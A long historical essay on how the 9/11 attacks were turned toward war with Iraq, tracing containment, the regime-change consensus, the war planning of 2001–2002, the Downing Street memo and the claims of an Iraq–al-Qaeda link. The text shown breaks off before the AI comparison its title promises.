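# How the 9/11 attacks were turned toward war with Iraq, and what the case suggests about an AI crisis blamed on a rival

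## Iraq policy before September 2001 and the terms needed to follow it

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist terrorist network that Osama bin Laden ran from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, in Pennsylvania and at the Pentagon. None of the hijackers was Iraqi. That October the United States went to war in Afghanistan against al-Qaeda and its Taliban hosts. It invaded Iraq on 19 March 2003, and Saddam Hussein's government fell three weeks later. President George W. Bush and senior officials had argued that Iraq refused to give up its weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and might hand them to terrorists. *Iraq* (Katzman 2004), an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, found that no significant evidence had emerged linking Iraq to the September attacks. The historian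 Joseph Stieb notes in *The Regime Change Consensus* that Iraq turned out to have neither large stockpiles of WMD nor active programmes to make them.

The wish to remove Saddam Hussein predated the 9/11 attacks by about ten years. For most of that time it coexisted with containment, a policy meant to keep Iraq weak without a war.

### Containment and the inspectors

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led coalition drove its army out in early 1991 but left Saddam Hussein in power. US officials expected the uprisings that followed to topple the regime, but the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, had survived the war largely intact and crushed the southern revolt within weeks. In April the United Nations Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to disclose its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programmes, let inspectors dismantle them and accept long-term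 monitoring. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it complied.

Containment grew out of these terms. Sanctions cut off most of Iraq's trade, though a later "oil-for-food" programme let it sell oil to buy civilian goods. American and allied aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over the north and south, and Stieb estimates that Saddam had little or no control over about 40 per cent of the country. The United States and its partners occasionally bombed Iraqi targets. UN inspectors handled disarmament, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responsible for the nuclear programme and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), responsible for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

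By March 1998, the inspectors had destroyed 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the whole of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, according to UNSCOM (1998). The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group, also lists 16 destroyed buildings that had been involved in nuclear weapons work.

They did this despite steady Iraqi deceit. Iraq denied having any biological weapons programme in its first declaration, in April 1991, according to a United Nations chronology, and kept denying it for four years. In the summer of 1991, after inspectors had photographed hidden nuclear equipment, Iraqi officials secretly destroyed part of what they had been hiding and, by their own account, kept no records. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation under Sir John Chilcot, describes how UNSCOM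 pieced this together. Without records, Iraq could not prove the destruction even where it had happened, and inspectors who had caught Iraqi officials in so many lies had little reason to believe them.

In its last full report, in January 1999, UNSCOM said it had "no confidence" that Iraq had destroyed all its bulk biological agent, or that no biological munitions remained. It also reasoned that if Iraq failed to settle the main open questions, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for the rest. The inspectors were describing gaps in Iraq's account and had not found hidden stockpiles, but a reader could easily assume that Iraq still had the weapons it had failed to account for.

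Inspections had stopped by then. On 5 August 1998 Iraq ended its cooperation with UNSCOM's disarmament work, and on 31 October it halted the monitoring too. It backed down in mid-November, when authorised American and British air strikes were hours away. A month later Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, reported that Iraq had withheld documents, emptied a building before an inspection and imposed new restrictions. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in the same week that his teams had received the cooperation they needed. Overnight on 15–16 December an American diplomat told the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, by telephone that the United States was asking its personnel to leave Iraq. Butler, who had received similar advice, withdrew his staff. The bombing, Operation Desert Fox, lasted from 16 to 19 December.

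The Iraq Inquiry's evidence indicates that the inspectors left before the bombing and that Iraq then refused to let them back in, though many later accounts say Saddam threw them out, and even Stieb writes that he "expelled" them. In March 1999 a UN panel warned that a long absence would raise the risk of Iraq rebuilding its programmes and might undo the assurance that inspectors had already achieved. The Security Council created a successor body, UNMOVIC, that December, but its inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. The bombing may have had more effect than anyone realised at the time. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, wrote in a memoir that officials learned only in 2003 how seriously it had damaged Iraq's capabilities.

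### How regime change became official policy

American presidents had been trying to remove Saddam Hussein quietly since 1991. According to press reports that Katzman collects, George H. W. Bush that spring approved a covert effort, funded with 15 to 20 million dollars, to promote a military coup. After a coup attempt failed in 1992, the funding was redirected to exile and Kurdish groups, especially the Iraqi National Congress under Ahmad Chalabi, a banker and mathematician. Both approaches failed. An offensive by Chalabi's group collapsed in March 1995. In June 1996 Iraqi security services, which had infiltrated a rival group of former officers, arrested or executed more than 100 of its sympathisers. That August Saddam's troops entered the Kurdish north and broke up the opposition's bases there.

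The public campaign came next. William Kristol and Robert Kagan founded the Project for the New American Century, a conservative foreign policy institute, in 1997, according to the Clinton Library. On 26 January 1998 it published the *Letter to President Clinton on Iraq* (1998), with eighteen signatures. The signatories argued that the United States could no longer rely on its partners to uphold the sanctions or to punish Iraq for blocking inspections. They warned that soon nobody would be able to tell with reasonable confidence whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that this uncertainty would itself be dangerous. They would accept only a strategy that "eliminates the possibility" of Iraq using or threatening to use such weapons. In the near term this meant a willingness to take military action, and in the long term "removing Saddam Hussein and his regime from power".

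No inspection can eliminate a possibility, so anyone who accepts this standard will find containment inadequate however well it is working. The letter's signatories named dangers to American troops in the region, to Israel and friendly Arab states, and to the world's oil supply, but they did not mention terrorism.

Several of the eighteen signers took office under George W. Bush three years later. Donald Rumsfeld became secretary of defense and Paul Wolfowitz his deputy. Richard Armitage became deputy secretary of state, John Bolton and Paula Dobriansky became under secretaries of state, and Robert Zoellick became US trade representative. Elliott Abrams and Zalmay Khalilzad joined the National Security Council staff, Peter Rodman went to the Pentagon, and Richard Perle chaired one of its advisory boards. Dick Cheney, the future vice president, had not signed.

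The signatories called for diplomatic, political and military efforts to remove Saddam but did not specify them. The plan then circulating in Washington came from Chalabi and a retired general, Wayne Downing. *The Iraq War* (2010), a National Security Archive study based on declassified documents, describes how Chalabi's fighters, backed by former US special forces, would set off defections in the Iraqi army. Washington would recognise the fighters as a provisional government, protect "liberated zones" from the air and give them Iraq's frozen assets. US ground forces would be only a reserve, with equipment kept in the region in case a president wanted to use them. Katzman writes that virtually no one in or outside Congress was advocating an American invasion at this time.

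Congress took up the cause that autumn, while Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. The House of Representatives passed the *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* by 360 votes to 38 on 5 October, and the Senate passed it unanimously two days later. President Bill Clinton signed it on 31 October, the day Iraq shut down UNSCOM's monitoring. In section 3 Congress declared that it "should be the policy of the United States to support efforts" to remove Saddam's regime and to promote a democratic government in its place. The president could give opposition groups up to 97 million dollars' worth of equipment, services and training from Pentagon stocks. The Act also provided 2 million dollars for broadcasting. Under section 8, apart from that aid, nothing in the Act was to be read as authorising the use of US armed forces.

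The Act required very little of the president. Clinton (1998), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called its powers "additional, discretionary authorities", and his administration used them sparingly. About 150 opposition members took courses at a Florida air base in subjects such as field medicine, logistics and broadcasting, but received no weapons or combat training. Clinton's officials held that the opposition would lose unless American forces fought beside it, and that Iraq was not threatening enough to justify that. In practice, they continued containment. But the goal of regime change now had a statute and a near-unanimous vote behind it, and later advocates of war could present it as settled American policy.

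### January to August 2001

The Bush administration spent its first months arguing about Iraq without changing much. Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, set out to repair containment with "smart sanctions", which would free civilian trade and tighten the ban on weapons technology. The Iraq Inquiry records that Britain, America's closest partner on Iraq, was pursuing much the same policy. Powell openly doubted the Iraqi exiles, and on a Middle East tour in February he barely raised regime change. Wolfowitz, a leading advocate of overthrow, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he did not yet see a "plausible plan" for it. Like Clinton, Bush at first refused the opposition lethal aid and combat training. He also abolished the separate State Department post for managing a transition in Iraq, but the administration kept funding Chalabi's group, which began satellite television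 broadcasts from London in August.

The administration was more active in private than this suggests. Three days after the inauguration, Powell asked his staff for background on regime change. According to the National Security Archive, at the first meeting of his senior national security officials in late January, Bush told the Pentagon to look into military options and the CIA to improve its intelligence on Iraq. In April, when the deputies of the main departments met to discuss terrorism, Wolfowitz tried to turn the conversation from bin Laden to Iraq. In July he proposed an American-protected enclave in southern Iraq that would expand to take in the oil fields, an idea Powell thought ludicrous.

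In a memo of 27 July, Rumsfeld told Rice that sanctions were failing and that within a few years the United States would "undoubtedly have to confront a Saddam armed with nuclear weapons". He set out options and asked for meetings to choose among them. On 1 August the deputies sent their superiors a top secret paper, "A Liberation Strategy", on aid to the Iraqi opposition and possible direct American military action. Powell warned the president that the strategy would be harder to carry out than its backers claimed. Bush called it "good contingency planning".

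These papers show, as the National Security Archive says, an intense focus on Iraq long before September, but they do not show a decision to invade. Wolfowitz and his colleagues were still mainly promoting the exiles' 1998 plan for an insurgency, with more American help. The clearest argument for a full invasion came from the new head of the CIA's Iraq operations, who concluded around August that a coup would fail and that only a large ground war would remove the regime. This was one officer's assessment of what overthrow would require, and no order followed. By early September Bush had a declared goal of regime change, but his cabinet was split, and the order to prepare for war came only after the attacks.

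### How containment lost its defenders

In that case containment was still the working policy just before the attacks, and it is odd that so few people argued for it afterwards. Stieb tries to explain why. He observes that most explanations of the war rest on the attacks and on the neoconservatives, the group around Wolfowitz, Kristol and Kagan who wanted to use American power to spread democracy. Neither explains why Democrats, liberal writers and much of the foreign policy establishment went along with the war.

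He answers that a "regime change consensus" had formed during the 1990s. Its central belief was that Iraq was a totalitarian state. If Saddam controlled everything, the reasoning went, outsiders could not moderate him, and he would never stop seeking WMD. Sanctions and inspections would eventually weaken, and he would break out of containment. Many who held this view thought even a coup would not be enough, because it would leave the Baath Party's system in place. Neoconservatives led the coalition, but it included members of both parties and liberal intellectuals. It also drew on religious and left-wing activists who opposed containment for a different reason, the misery that sanctions caused ordinary Iraqis.

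Stieb only partly accepts the simpler explanation, offered by Rumsfeld and others, that containment lost support because it had broken down by 2001. He agrees that support for sanctions was fading, the inspectors had gone and Saddam looked secure. But Iraq's army and economy were still weak, most of its WMD had gone, and it backed down when the United States threatened retaliation. He also points out that many critics had rejected containment almost from the start, well before the crises of 1997 and 1998, so its later troubles cannot have turned them against it.

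That last point is the strongest in his argument. The point about weapons needs care, because nobody outside Iraq could confirm before 2003 how thoroughly the inspectors had succeeded. A fair-minded official in 2001 could have judged containment shaky but could not easily have shown that invasion was the remedy, and according to Stieb few in the consensus were calling for an invasion. Some well-known figures, including Brent Scowcroft, the elder Bush's national security adviser, kept defending a repaired version of containment, but they were a minority. Most of those who had doubts about war in 2002 had already conceded that Saddam had to go and were arguing about how to remove him.

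### Windows, focusing events, threat inflation and estimates

A proposal can have powerful supporters for years without being carried out, as happened with regime change in Iraq before September 2001. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard explanation, drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In Kingdon's model, problems, proposals and politics develop separately. Problems are conditions that officials come to believe they must do something about. Proposals are the work of specialists, staff and lobbyists, who often draft them long before anyone asks for them. Politics covers elections, the public mood and changes of government. The three usually stay separate, but occasionally a policy window opens, which is a short period when a stalled proposal can be adopted. Its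 advocates then hurry to attach it to whatever problem has become urgent, which Kingdon called coupling.

A solution may therefore be older than the problem it is supposed to solve. Kingdon's example was urban mass transit. Its supporters promoted the same buses and trains first as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to clean the air when pollution became the national worry, and then as a way to save fuel after the oil shocks of the 1970s. This is not necessarily dishonest, since mass transit may do all three, but one still has to judge from the evidence whether a proposal fits each new problem.

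A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem and can open a policy window. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, but the following year it passed a law that dealt with the danger the accident had exposed.

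Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. In the late 1950s American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. Many of those who raised the alarm believed it, but a sincere claim is still threat inflation if it goes beyond the evidence.

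Some of that evidence reaches policymakers as a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on one question. Agencies that disagree can record a dissent in the text. An NIE carries great authority in Washington, though it is usually based on fragmentary evidence and can be badly wrong. In a September 1962 estimate, the agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba. Less than a month later, an American spy plane photographed the launch sites.

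## From the attacks to a war plan, September 2001 to July 2002

On the afternoon of 11 September, Donald Rumsfeld told General Richard Myers, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how he wanted to respond to the attacks. According to notes taken by his aide Stephen Cambone, Rumsfeld's instinct was to "Hit S. H. @same time; Not only UBL", meaning Saddam Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden, and to "go massive—sweep it all up". *Why We Went to War on Iraq*, an essay by the historian Melvyn Leffler for the History News Network, quotes these lines. CBS News, which reported the notes in September 2002, also quoted Rumsfeld's condition that he get the "best info fast" to judge whether it was good enough to justify hitting Saddam. A blogger later obtained partly redacted copies through a freedom of information request, as Truthdig's *See Actual Notes From Rumsfeld-9/11 Meeting* recounts.

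Rumsfeld later explained that he had been considering Saddam, bin Laden or someone else as the culprit, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official bipartisan inquiry into the attacks. That is believable for the first few hours. But the National Security Archive points out that he also told a Pentagon lawyer to get "support" from Paul Wolfowitz for a link between Saddam and bin Laden, so he was already looking for evidence on one side. At the president's war council that night, he named Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Iran as countries that might have harboured the attackers, and wondered aloud how much evidence the United States would need to deal with them.

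Bush himself suspected Iraq. He told the Commission that it had been an enemy for eleven years and that, as a former pilot, he had noticed how well some of the hijackers flew. He also wondered about Iran. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, recalled the president telling him on the evening of 12 September to "see if Saddam did this." Bush disputed the details but accepted that he might have asked. On 18 September Clarke's office reported that it had found no "compelling case" for an Iraqi role.

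### Camp David and the order of 17 September

Bush took his advisers to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, for the weekend of 15–16 September. A Pentagon briefing paper proposed three priority targets for initial action: al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Iraq. It argued that al-Qaeda and Iraq posed a strategic threat to the United States, and cited Iraq's involvement in terrorism and its interest in WMD. Wolfowitz argued for striking Iraq in "this round" of the war. Colin Powell later told the Commission that Wolfowitz could not justify his belief that Iraq was behind the attacks. Powell said Wolfowitz had always thought Iraq had to be dealt with and "saw this as one way of using this event" to do it.

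Powell was describing what Kingdon called coupling, though he opposed the idea and may not have described it generously. The Pentagon also had practical reasons to look at Iraq, unrelated to who had carried out the attacks. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, which ran American operations in the Middle East, had no ready plan for eliminating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, and Rumsfeld complained that Iraq had better targets. Leffler writes that defence officials thought Iraq might offer the best chance to demonstrate American resolve.

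Wolfowitz lost the argument. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002* sets out the participants' later written accounts. Powell and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, advised against attacking Iraq. Dick Cheney thought the United States would have to address the threat from Saddam, but said this was "not a good time" and would lose momentum. Tenet remembered an informal vote of four to none against including Iraq, with Rumsfeld abstaining. In a television interview soon after the attacks, quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, Cheney said that Saddam was "bottled up" and answered no when asked whether there was evidence that Iraq had taken part in the attacks.

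Bush put off action against Iraq but did not rule it out. On 16 September he told Condoleezza Rice that the focus would be on Afghanistan, but that he still wanted plans for Iraq in case it took some action or turned out to have been involved in the attacks. His orders the next day for the first phase of the war mostly concerned the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the defence of the United States. He also ordered the Defense Department to be ready to deal with Iraq if Baghdad acted against American interests, with plans that might include occupying Iraqi oil fields.

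The 9/11 Commission describes the order as conditional, though some later press accounts treated it as the start of preparations for an invasion. Bush's conduct over the next few days fits the Commission's description. On 20 September he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that Iraq was not the immediate problem. When Franks asked shortly after the attacks for more planning on Iraq, Bush turned him down, as he had in the summer. These responses are hard to reconcile with the idea that he immediately seized on the attacks to carry out an invasion he already wanted.

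### Anthrax, and small chances of great harm

Wolfowitz kept pressing, and on 17 September he wrote to Rumsfeld that if there was even a 10 per cent chance that Saddam was behind the attacks, the government should give maximum priority to eliminating that threat. He put the odds at "far more" than that. His evidence was poor, consisting of Saddam's record, Saddam's praise for the attacks, and a theory that Iraq had been behind the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. But a reader who thought his estimate much too high could still accept his rule that a 10 per cent chance was enough to justify maximum priority. In a second memo the next day, he blamed a "failure of imagination" for the neglect of the threat from suicide pilots. The Commission later used much the same words about the government as a whole.

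After the attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations in September and to two Democratic senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, in October. Five people died and seventeen fell ill. Some of the letters carried the date of the September attacks and the words "Allah is great". Iraq had admitted in the 1990s that it had produced anthrax as a weapon, and in late October ABC News reported that tests had found an additive associated with the Iraqi programme. The report was wrong, and the White House denied it.

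The FBI eventually traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. In 2008 it named a scientist there, Bruce Ivins, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. Attribution, the judgment of who is responsible for an attack and with what certainty, thus took about seven years and remains open to some doubt. Officials in the autumn of 2001 knew only that someone was killing Americans with a biological weapon a few weeks after the hijackings. Such attacks had been a subject for planning exercises, and many officials now expected worse.

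Cheney made the best-known statement of the new attitude to risk. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a briefing in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was a one per cent chance that they were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". The wording comes from Suskind's sources. Suskind argues that the same reasoning, which Cheney had applied to Pakistan, later shaped policy towards Iraq.

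This reasoning is partly sensible. Planners usually multiply the harm from a danger by its likelihood, so a one per cent chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people counts as 1,000 expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. After September 2001 it was also reasonable to suspect that the agencies had been setting such chances too low. But treating one per cent as certainty overstates the danger a hundredfold and gives no way of comparing one small chance with another. War also carried small chances of disaster. The Iraq Inquiry reports that officials at the British Ministry of Defence warned their minister in July 2002 that al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups would benefit most if the Americans had to besiege Baghdad. Record (2008) objects in *Why the Bush Administration Invaded Iraq* that if the fear was nuclear material reaching al-Qaeda, the most likely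 source was poorly guarded storage sites in Russia.

### The order to plan a war

Serious planning began during the war in Afghanistan. According to a memoir by Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, which the National Security Archive draws on, Rumsfeld asked the Joint Chiefs on 29 September for options to find WMD and change the regime. He had in mind 250,000 troops and a campaign of one or two months. On 21 November, a week after the Taliban fled Kabul, Bush told Rumsfeld to start updating the Iraq war plan and to keep it secret. Rumsfeld thought the existing plan, which called for about 500,000 troops and some seven months of deployment, was far too large and far too slow.

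On 27 November he flew to Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to brief Franks alone. The talking points he had prepared with Wolfowitz and Feith outlined a plan for war under the heading "Focus on WMD". American forces would aim at the "decapitation" of the Iraqi government and begin attacking before all the troops had arrived. Washington would recognise a provisional government and give it the revenue from captured oil fields, much as Ahmad Chalabi and Wayne Downing had proposed in the 1990s. Feith added that, unlike in Afghanistan, it was important to have ideas in advance about who would rule afterwards. An "influence campaign" to prepare opinion would start on a date yet to be set.

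The notes also list ways the war might start. Saddam might move against the Kurds in the north, the United States might discover that he was connected to the September attacks or to the anthrax letters, or there might be a dispute over weapons inspections. On inspections, Rumsfeld wrote, "Start now thinking about inspection demands."

Military planners have to consider how a war might begin, so the list alone does not show a plot. But its entries have little in common except that each would lead to the same invasion, and two of them depended on evidence that nobody had. An inspection dispute was the only one Washington could influence, through the demands it chose to make. The Archive's editors suggest, with a "perhaps", that Rumsfeld meant such a dispute could be provoked. He may equally have wanted demands strict enough to stop Iraq cheating as it had in the 1990s. Either way, two months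 after the attacks the Pentagon had an outline of the war and several possible reasons for it.

The public heard nothing of this. A Time reporter who flew to Tampa on Rumsfeld's plane recalls that Iraq did not come up at the press conference Rumsfeld and Franks gave that day. In a 3 December note published by the National Security Archive, Rumsfeld told Wolfowitz to "get a team together" to make the case for whatever the United States did after Afghanistan.

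Franks presented his concept for an invasion to Bush on 28 December. He wrote in his memoir that from then on he worked on refining the plan and finding the forces, bases and supplies for it. Bush closed the meeting by telling his advisers to stay optimistic that diplomacy and international pressure would disarm Iraq, but said that if they failed "we have to have other options". This remark can support either side of the later argument about when Bush decided on war. It is quoted in a second study of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2010), with an analysis by John Prados and Christopher Ames.

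### The "axis of evil"

In the State of the Union address on 29 January 2002, Bush named North Korea, Iran and Iraq and said that such states and their terrorist allies formed an "axis of evil". He gave North Korea and Iran one sentence each and Iraq five. He said that Iraq had plotted for over a decade to develop anthrax, nerve gas and nuclear weapons, and that it had "kicked out the inspectors". In fact, the UN had withdrawn them in December 1998, after Iraq obstructed their work and just before American and British air strikes. Bush warned that such regimes could give their weapons to terrorists, and promised not to wait while dangers gathered.

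Bush did not accuse any of the three of taking part in the September attacks. Iran was an enemy of the Taliban and had just helped American diplomats set up a new Afghan government. In September Bush had defined the enemy as the terrorists and the governments that harboured or supported them, and an investigation could in principle clear a government of that charge. Now he was defining the danger by a regime's hostility and the weapons it might have. Neither Clarke's finding of 18 September nor anything else investigators might learn about the hijackers could clear a government of that. Iraq fitted the new description well, because many questions about its weapons were still unanswered when the inspectors left.

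Bush and his colleagues spelled out the implications of this over the next few months. At the West Point military academy on 1 June, Bush claimed a right to act first against countries that were becoming threats by developing WMD. Rumsfeld told NATO ministers soon afterwards that "absolute proof cannot be a precondition for action".

Military preparations went ahead at the same time. Franks briefed the president on 7 February and advised that the best time to fight would be from December to March or April. Five days later Powell told a Senate committee that Bush had no invasion plan on his desk, and Bush repeated this for months. In March Cheney toured the Middle East to ask for support and found it only in Qatar. By April the Army had ordered the 101st Airborne Division to prepare to deploy. American aircraft patrolling the southern no-fly zone expanded their targets from air defences to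 include the communications Baghdad would need to respond to an invasion. According to the National Security Archive, Bush ordered forces to the Persian Gulf on 30 June in readiness to invade.

### The British view from Washington

The British government had a closer view of all this than any other foreign government. Blair spent a weekend in April at Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, just after Bush had told an interviewer, "I made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." The two leaders talked alone, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Michael Smith, the journalist who later received the leaked British papers, believes they agreed on war. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, denied that there was any "undertaking in blood". Blair told his foreign policy adviser, David Manning, that Bush had conceded that Washington would adjust its approach if Saddam let the inspectors in.

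By July Manning was less hopeful. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, had met Rice in Washington on 19 July. According to the Iraq Inquiry's summary, he reported that the Americans had already decided on action and that only "how and when" remained. Another senior American official told Dearlove that the administration meant to set the threshold for inspections so high that Iraq could not hold up American policy. Manning passed this to Blair, commenting that there was "not much doubt" the administration was bent on action soon.

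Blair met his ministers and advisers on 23 July. Manning's colleague Matthew Rycroft wrote the secret record that became known as the Downing Street memo. Its best-known passage summarises Dearlove as saying that military action was now "seen as inevitable". Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and would justify this by the danger of terrorism combined with WMD, Dearlove said, but "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

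In the same discussion, Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, said the case was thin because Saddam was not threatening his neighbours and had less WMD capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. He proposed an ultimatum to readmit the inspectors, which would help with the legal justification for force. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, warned that a wish for regime change was not a legal basis for war. Blair replied that it would make a big difference "politically and legally" if Saddam refused the inspectors. The group agreed to work on the assumption that Britain would take part in any military action, but took no firm decisions. Lord Wilson, then the head of the civil service, remembered it as a "taking stock" meeting at which some of the language suggested that war was closer than he had imagined.

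The *Sunday Times* published the memo in May 2005, during a British election campaign. Critics of the war saw it as the proof they had lacked. Danner (2005), in *The Secret Way to War*, read it as confirmation that Bush had decided on war by July 2002 at the latest and had only to justify it. Bush replied in June that he had not wanted to use the military, which was "the last option" (Lawrence Journal-World, 2005). *The New York Times* pointed to another leaked paper, in which British officials wrote that Washington had made "no political decisions" to invade. Mother Jones' *More British Memos* (2005) countered that the memos together showed a decision already made and a search for ways to sell it.

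Much of the argument was about the word "fixed". To many American readers it meant that officials had rigged the evidence. Dearlove thought Rycroft had misrepresented him and asked at the time for a correction. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, April to July 2002* confirms that he made the request. He said he had been talking about attempts to "join up terrorism and Iraq", with which he radically disagreed. He accepted that he might well have said "fitted" after he was shown a note Goldsmith had made during the meeting. Tenet wrote in his memoir that Dearlove had complained to him about people around Cheney "playing fast and loose with the evidence", but had never meant that anyone was fixing the intelligence itself. Rycroft checked his notes, consulted others who had been present and left the record as it was. He told the Iraq Inquiry he had taken Dearlove to mean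 that intelligence would become part of the public case for a policy of regime change that was already known.

"Fitted" is a milder word, but it still means that the policy came first and the evidence was brought in to support it. The memo is weaker support for a charge of fabrication, because it is one official's summary of another's impressions of talks with Bush's subordinates, and the American agencies had not yet written their main estimate of Iraq's weapons. It is good evidence of the mood among those subordinates, because it agrees with Dearlove's own report and Manning's comment on that report, both written before the meeting.

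### Why weapons became the main argument

In May 2003, a few weeks after Baghdad fell, Wolfowitz gave an interview to Sam Tanenhaus of *Vanity Fair*. The magazine quoted him as saying that "for bureaucratic reasons" the administration had settled on WMD because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. By then American troops were searching for the weapons without success, and many readers took the remark as an admission that the weapons had been a pretext.

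In the Pentagon's fuller transcript, Wolfowitz said that for reasons to do with the government bureaucracy "we settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on". He then said there had always been "three fundamental concerns": WMD, support for terrorism, and the criminal treatment of the Iraqi people. Feith cites this passage in the notes to War and Decision's *Chapter 10*. Wolfowitz added a fourth concern, the connection between the first two. He said Saddam's treatment of Iraqis was a reason to help them, but not by itself a reason to risk American lives on such a scale. Officials disagreed most about links to terrorism, which left the weapons as the issue they could agree on.

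Wolfowitz was describing how a group of officials with several motives chose which one to put first. He did not say that he or anyone else had disbelieved in the weapons. The officials had at least ten aims, according to Record, including intimidating Iran and North Korea, building a model democracy and proving the Pentagon's new way of war. People who disagreed about most of these aims could still support disarming Iraq.

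Allies pushed in the same direction. In December 2001 the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that France and Germany would find an attack on Iraq very hard to accept without "incontrovertible" evidence of a link to the September attacks. It also noted that the French, German and British governments shared Washington's worries about Iraqi WMD. The UN had demanded Iraq's disarmament but never Saddam's removal, so Straw and Goldsmith kept coming back to the inspectors. On 28 July 2002 Blair wrote to Bush that he had heard Washington thought it unnecessary to set out the evidence, and that he disagreed (The Intercept, 2016).

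Many officials did see the weapons as the main issue. Feith, quoted by 911plus, says the "Focus on WMD" heading reflected Rumsfeld's view that the chief danger in the war on terror was an extremist group with a biological or nuclear weapon, and his fear that Iraq might supply it. Officials could sincerely believe this argument and still emphasize it because it was convenient. But the emphasis had a drawback, since the public case for war now depended on a factual claim that an occupying army could check.

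### When did Bush decide?

Prados and Ames, in the National Security Archive's study, date the decision to go to war to long before any ultimatum to Iraq. In the declassified papers they found plenty of evidence of military planning and the recruitment of allies, but no sign that senior officials ever seriously considered an alternative to war. They also allow that leaders may have ordered contingency plans and then carried them out without ever stopping to choose, a possibility they consider just as bleak. Early in July 2002 Richard Haass, Powell's head of policy planning, told Rice he was worried that Iraq would come to dominate the administration's foreign policy. She replied that the president had made up his mind.

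Leffler disagrees in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), which presents Bush as pursuing coercive diplomacy, the use of threatened force to make an opponent give way. Bush hoped that under enough pressure Saddam would admit inspectors and give up his weapons, or flee, or fall to a coup. On this account, the invasion was not inevitable, and Bush settled on it only after many months, when he judged that Saddam was still obstructing the inspectors and that American credibility was at stake. Leffler does not present the policy as well run. A review in Lawfare explains that Bush's goals of regime change and disarmament were in tension, because Saddam had little reason to disarm for a government that intended to remove him anyway.

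The disagreement comes partly from the sources. Michael Ard, who reviewed the book for the CIA, praises Leffler for adding interviews with key participants to a careful reading of the documents. The blog Musings on Iraq (2023) regards those interviews as the book's main fault, because former officials were still justifying the war. It also objects that Leffler missed how far American debate had moved towards regime change in the 1990s. But the written record is biased too, because war planning produces many documents and a president's private doubts may go unrecorded.

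Troop movements cannot settle whether Bush was set on war either, since a president who only wanted Saddam to believe a threat would also have sent forces to the Gulf. It is more telling to ask what Bush would have accepted as success. If he was practising coercive diplomacy, some inspection result must have been enough for him to leave Saddam in power and not invade. His concession to Blair at Crawford and his remark to Franks in December suggest that there was such a result, but his statement in April that Saddam had to go and Dearlove's report about the inspection threshold suggest otherwise. Pentagon officials wrote that spring that they needed to "stay one step ahead" of the UN's talks with Iraq, and wanted American experts to run any inspections. Washington made no diplomatic effort of its own in the first half of 2002 to get inspectors back into Iraq.

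On balance, the documents suggest that Bush had decided by April 2002 to remove Saddam, but chose the means later. By July his government was preparing an invasion as the most likely way to do it. Bush could still have called it off, and Leffler is right that no paper from these months contains a final order to attack. But few in Washington saw much chance of an outcome that would have stopped him, such as Saddam's flight, a coup, or a surrender complete enough to convince people who expected Saddam to cheat.

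## The claim that Iraq was allied with al-Qaeda

By the summer of 2002 the Pentagon was preparing an invasion, but officials still had to explain what Iraq had to do with the 9/11 attacks. Some claimed that Iraqi officials and al-Qaeda members had been in contact. A stronger claim was that the two sides had cooperated, for instance on training or shelter, and the most serious was that Iraq had taken part in the attacks. Evidence of contact is weak evidence of cooperation, because intelligence services routinely meet people they distrust or want to spy on. Cooperation would not show that Iraq took part in the attacks, since a government can help a group without knowing its plans.

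Bush claimed outright that Iraq and al-Qaeda had been in contact and had cooperated. In Cincinnati on 7 October 2002 he spoke of "high-level contacts that go back a decade" and said that Iraq had "trained al Qaeda members in bomb-making and poisons and deadly gases". He never said that Iraq had helped with the attacks. When a reporter asked him on 31 January 2003 about a direct link between Saddam and the attackers, he answered, "I can't make that claim."

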